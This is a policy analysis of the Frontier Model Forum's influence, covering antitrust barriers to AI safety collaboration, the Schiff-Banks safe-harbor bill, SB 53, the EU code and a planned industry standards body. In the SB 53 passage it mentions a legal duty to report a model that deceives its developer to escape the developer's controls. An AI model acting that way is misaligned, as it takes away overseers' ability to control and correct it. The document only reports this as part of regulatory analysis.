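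US antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Courts treat price-fixing and agreements to divide up a market as illegal per se, so firms can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

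A warning about one jailbreak probably carries little legal risk, but information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive. If a firm tells its competitors that an unreleased model can carry out advanced cyberattacks, it also tells them roughly how strong the model is and perhaps that a launch is near. They could use this to adjust their own prices or release dates. An agreement to delay releases is riskier still, because a court could see it as a restriction on output, which is a classic form of collusion.

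Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew guidelines they had published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for joint work that was unlikely to harm competition. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect changes in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

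In 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. RAND and several other organisations urged them to cover AI security. By August, according to Just Security, the agencies hadn't issued any guidance on AI security. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had sounded open to the idea in April. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he welcomed "creative solutions" but said his division was monitoring collaboration between AI firms.

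A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal, but this often takes months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that is already circulating. But according to the summary of antitrust lawyer Evan Miller's argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

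U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 to create an antitrust safe harbor for this work. The bill would cover six kinds of risk, including weapons development, loss of control over AI systems, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

The bill would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance to deal with a covered risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, as long as the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They wouldn't need approval, but the department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case or if their plan was likely to increase the overall risk.

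The protection would be an affirmative defence, so a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. No more than an insubstantial part of its action could serve another purpose. Companies receiving information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

This test could make the bill less useful against distillation. Firms that work together to stop copying both reduce a security risk and protect their revenue. They would have to convince a court that protecting revenue was an insubstantial purpose, so cautious lawyers might still advise them not to act.

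The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption the following year. Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) argues that AI threats have no equivalent protection. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the 2015 law already covers some sharing about AI threats, but thinks explicit protection would be safer. In February 2026, Congress extended the 2015 law only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

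The bill hasn't advanced far. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and the House has a bipartisan companion bill. On 13 July, sponsors Schiff and Banks also filed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) issue lists the amendment as lying "on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation.

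### Safe harbor or cover for collusion?

The main argument for the bill is that guidance from federal agencies can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The case shows why a company might want protection from more than government prosecution, though it isn't about the Forum's agreement. Just Security also argues that the bill's conditions make abuse very unlikely, though its authors advised the sponsors on the bill.

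Critics worry that companies would use safety as an excuse to avoid competition. If the leading developers all delayed their next models, none would fall behind, and all could save money while customers waited for better products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse".

The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let a society of professional engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

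In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But by September, Ferguson was questioning the sincerity of AI companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption the following month as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors.

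The case for protecting the exchange of information about jailbreaks and attacks is much stronger than the case for protecting agreements to delay. Sharing a jailbreak lets each firm fix its own model and still compete, whereas a delay directly reduces what customers can buy. The bill's safeguards are also weaker for delays. Its protection for exchanging information excludes price-fixing, boycotts and market-sharing, but its protection for delays has no matching clause, and the public couldn't see the notices companies send to the Justice Department. Congress could protect information-sharing now and require public approval for any agreement to slow down.

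## Have its outputs changed industry practice or public policy?

Almost all the public evidence of the Forum's influence consists of laws and company policies that resemble its papers. The resemblance can have many causes, because the papers largely describe what the Forum's members already do. A citation would show that the people who wrote a law or policy had at least consulted the papers. The most direct evidence would be someone involved in a decision saying that the Forum's work changed it.

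### Did the Forum pioneer frontier AI frameworks?

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" frontier AI frameworks. According to its list of publications, it published its first paper on the subject on 8 November 2024. Three of its six current members already had a framework by then.

| Member | First framework | Compared with the Forum's first brief |
|---|---|---|
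| Anthropic | September 2023 | 14 months before |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 11 months before |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 months before |
| Meta | February 2025 | 3 months after |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 3 months after |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 3 months after |

Anthropic published its policy, the first such framework, eight weeks after the Forum's launch, when the Forum still had no director. It thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for its help but did not credit the Forum.

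The timing of the other three firms' frameworks fits the Forum's claim better. But all three firms had promised in Seoul to publish a framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, and they had three published examples to learn from. The deadline and the examples are enough to explain what they did. The Forum may have helped them in private, but its second brief, on thresholds, came out on 7 February, too late for the published version to have shaped their frameworks.

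The claim that the Forum has changed industry practice is easier to defend if it counts its members' work as its own. Its papers mostly compared and explained policies that developers had already created. Its annual report highlights an "emerging industry consensus" on a biological threshold, but all six members already had such a threshold.

The number of companies with a frontier AI safety framework more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). The Forum's papers were at most one cause among several, since the Seoul deadline and new legal duties in the European Union came in the same year.

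### Have members' frameworks become more alike?

The vocabulary of Forum members' policies did not converge after 2025, though the policies should have become more alike if the Forum's reports were changing them. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI used "High" and "Critical" thresholds, Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels" and Anthropic used "AI Safety Levels". All three sets of terms are older than the Forum's "enabling capability threshold", which is a general label for them.

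Members' safety policies have also diverged. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and in September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The Forum's report on which risks to cover came out between the two decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and weakened an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The members' different baselines for biological risk are another sign that their discussions haven't produced a common standard.

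The evidence of influence is better for the research the Forum supports. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models included results on SecureBio's virology test, and xAI, which isn't a Forum member, listed the test in its risk framework that August. These citations show developers using the test to assess their models. Credit for the test belongs first to SecureBio and then to the AI Safety Fund, which awarded the grant for it before the Forum began running the fund.

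For direct testimony that its work changed members' decisions, there is only the Forum's own unspecific statement about the benefits of information sharing.

### The EU code and California's SB 53

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two months later, California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. Both closely resemble the Forum's reports, because they require a developer to write a framework, set thresholds, assess its models and apply safeguards. They differ from the reports most on matters that the Forum left for developers to decide.

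| | Forum's papers | EU code, safety and security chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, and loss of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
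| Who sets thresholds | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to regulators | The developer, which must publish its approach |
| Outside assessment | "Where appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Precise legal duties, with near misses in voluntary channels | To the EU's AI Office, within 2–15 days | To a state office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
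| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic design of the EU code can't have come from the Forum's framework papers. The code's first draft, released on 14 November 2024, already required a safety and security framework, and the Forum had published its first brief on frameworks only six days earlier. The Forum's later reports could have affected the details, but there is no public request from the Forum to compare with the final text, because all five of its published comments went to the US government. Its members could also try to influence the code themselves, since AI companies took part in the consultation directly. Five of the six members signed the code, and Meta refused.

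SB 53 matches the Forum's wording more closely, using its exact term, "frontier AI framework", for the document that developers must publish. In July 2025 the bill used "safety and security protocol". Legislators changed the term in September, after the Forum had used "frontier AI framework" in the titles of its reports. But Meta had also titled its own policy *Frontier AI Framework* in February, so the shared wording doesn't show where the legislators found the term.

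Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, credited a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said SB 53 would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers were already doing. If so, the Forum's contribution to the law depends on how far it had shaped those practices.

California's law may give the Forum's papers a legal use, because large developers must explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is an obvious source of these. But the law goes further on near misses than the Forum later recommended. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside testing and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

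### NIST and the AI Action Plan

The Forum has sent most of its comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. In September 2024, it commented on NIST's draft guidance for preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST's second draft, published in January 2025, put more weight on the danger a model adds beyond existing tools and added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Both changes brought the draft closer to the approach in the Forum's later reports. But dozens of others had also commented, and supporters of openly released models had been pressing for the first change since early 2024.

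The Forum's comment on agent security could not have prompted the NIST initiative on standards for AI agents that Meserole praised in June 2026. NIST announced the initiative on 17 February, almost three weeks before the Forum submitted its comment. The comment could still affect the guidance that comes out of the initiative.

The Forum has described its policy requests most clearly in the case of the government's AI Action Plan. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript in which Meserole says the Forum had urged the government to build expertise in testing AI. The plan, released in July 2025, gave a larger testing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. This matched the Forum's request, but the White House had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan,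 and CAISI's predecessor had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Meserole said the Forum was pleased with the decision but did not claim that the Forum had caused it.

The Forum's influence could be easier to identify in a formal standard, because outsiders could check the text for wording or methods from the Forum's technical reports. INCITS, a US body that develops information technology standards, has a project on a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. Meserole cited the project to Congress as an example of efforts to standardise frontier AI frameworks, and said that the Forum contributes to standards work.

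### The June 2026 testimony

On 4 June 2026, Meserole testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Many politicians were alarmed that the most capable new models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Meserole argued in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that these abilities were in line with long-standing trends. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so. The leading models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%.

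Meserole's three main requests on information sharing were that policymakers strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, explain what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and clarify when information that companies voluntarily give to agencies could become public. He said he would refrain from advocating specific policies, in keeping with the Forum's rule against lobbying, but his preference for existing channels is a policy position that favours the Forum, which runs one of them.

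Meserole also testified that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels for information about AI capabilities. Yet he described policymakers' awareness of the trend in cyber capabilities as relatively low, and said this was the third time in three or four years that an advance had surprised them but not the experts. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments, so by its own director's account this part of its work had fallen short.

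After Meserole raised the antitrust problem, the subcommittee's chair, Andy Ogles, invited the witnesses to send him ideas for reform. Seven weeks later, Senators Schiff and Banks introduced their antitrust bill. A Just Security article by people who had advised the sponsors quoted Meserole's testimony in support of the bill. That doesn't show that the testimony prompted the bill, which goes further than the guidance he asked for.

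### Criticism of self-regulation

Critics have objected since the Forum's launch that its members are writing their own rules. In July 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by asserting that they could regulate themselves. The Forum usually answers that the work needs expertise, that developers know their models best, and that it consults outside specialists. Meserole told Congress that public-private partnerships to assess AI are hard to run without people who understand testing. The need for expertise is a good reason for developers to help write standards, but it doesn't explain why their employees hold every seat on the Forum's board. The outside advisory board that the founders promised in 2023 would have partly addressed the objection.

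The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem. At the June hearing, Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called for legally binding rules, "no voluntary pledges", and said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. She praised a bill that Illinois lawmakers had just passed, which requires outside audits of developers' safety practices. Her colleague Seth Magaziner said a voluntary system meant "just crossing our fingers" that the next developer would behave well. Neither was talking about the Forum specifically, but the objection also applies to its guidance.

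Supporters of voluntary work can reply that companies can agree on practices faster than Congress can pass laws, and that legislators can then build on those practices. SB 53 offers some support for this, since it made it unlawful for large developers to break frameworks they had first published voluntarily. But the firms faced penalties only after California acted, so the example also supports Ramirez's case for legislation.

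Others object that a few large firms are deciding for everyone. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. He was criticizing the biggest labs, not the Forum, but Cohere has no vote at the Forum even though it has published its own framework. The Forum can point out that anyone may read its papers and that it has planned to share information with outside developers. That would let smaller firms use its work but not decide what goes into it.

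### A separate Standards Authority

The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for another organisation grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, which would have to cover top researchers and the computing power for large-scale tests. He modelled the idea on FINRA, the regulator for US stockbrokers. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on something similar.

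The Forum's outputs have not changed industry practice or public policy. The fullest account of plans for a new AI safety body is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article relaying reporting by The Information. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were holding talks even before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

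On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how they should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments
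- certify independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but some members doubted it had enough resources. The group also hadn't settled who would belong to the authority, though the planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. The authority would define which models need evaluation, and critics worry that this would let the three leaders set conditions for competitors who hadn't helped write them.

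The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. As reported, the new authority would have no government supervisor, and Stan notes that the companies haven't set out its enforcement powers. A developer that disliked its findings might leave.

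The White House soon confirmed that it preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amazon and Microsoft, the Forum's other two members, were not among the signatories. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Someone will have to decide who is qualified to do the audits, and the planned authority is an obvious candidate. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in early December there was still no public sign of it.

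The stalled executive order explains why the three firms went ahead without the government, but not why they didn't give the job to the Forum. The Forum's weaknesses are a likely reason. Its budget was too small to pay for the testing that Hassabis described, and it has no power to audit anyone. Meta also has a seat on its board, and Zuckerberg had just helped to block a stronger regulator. The three firms broadly agree, so they can move faster than the Forum's six members, who don't.

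The Forum may also have influenced the plan indirectly. It had published papers on outside assessment and incident reporting, two of the authority's main subjects, and its members had spent three years discussing them. But this is again only a resemblance, and the plan's known origins are Hassabis's proposal and FINRA. According to 李, one person who had taken part in the Forum's work was sceptical of the whole approach and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up new institutions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's support for another new institution already under way, Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors.

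The evidence for the Forum's weakness is stronger, because the Forum lacks most of the powers planned for the new authority. But the two explanations are compatible, and the authority could save time by starting from the Forum's lists of tests and safeguards. It would still have to decide what counts as passing, which the Forum's members have never agreed on.
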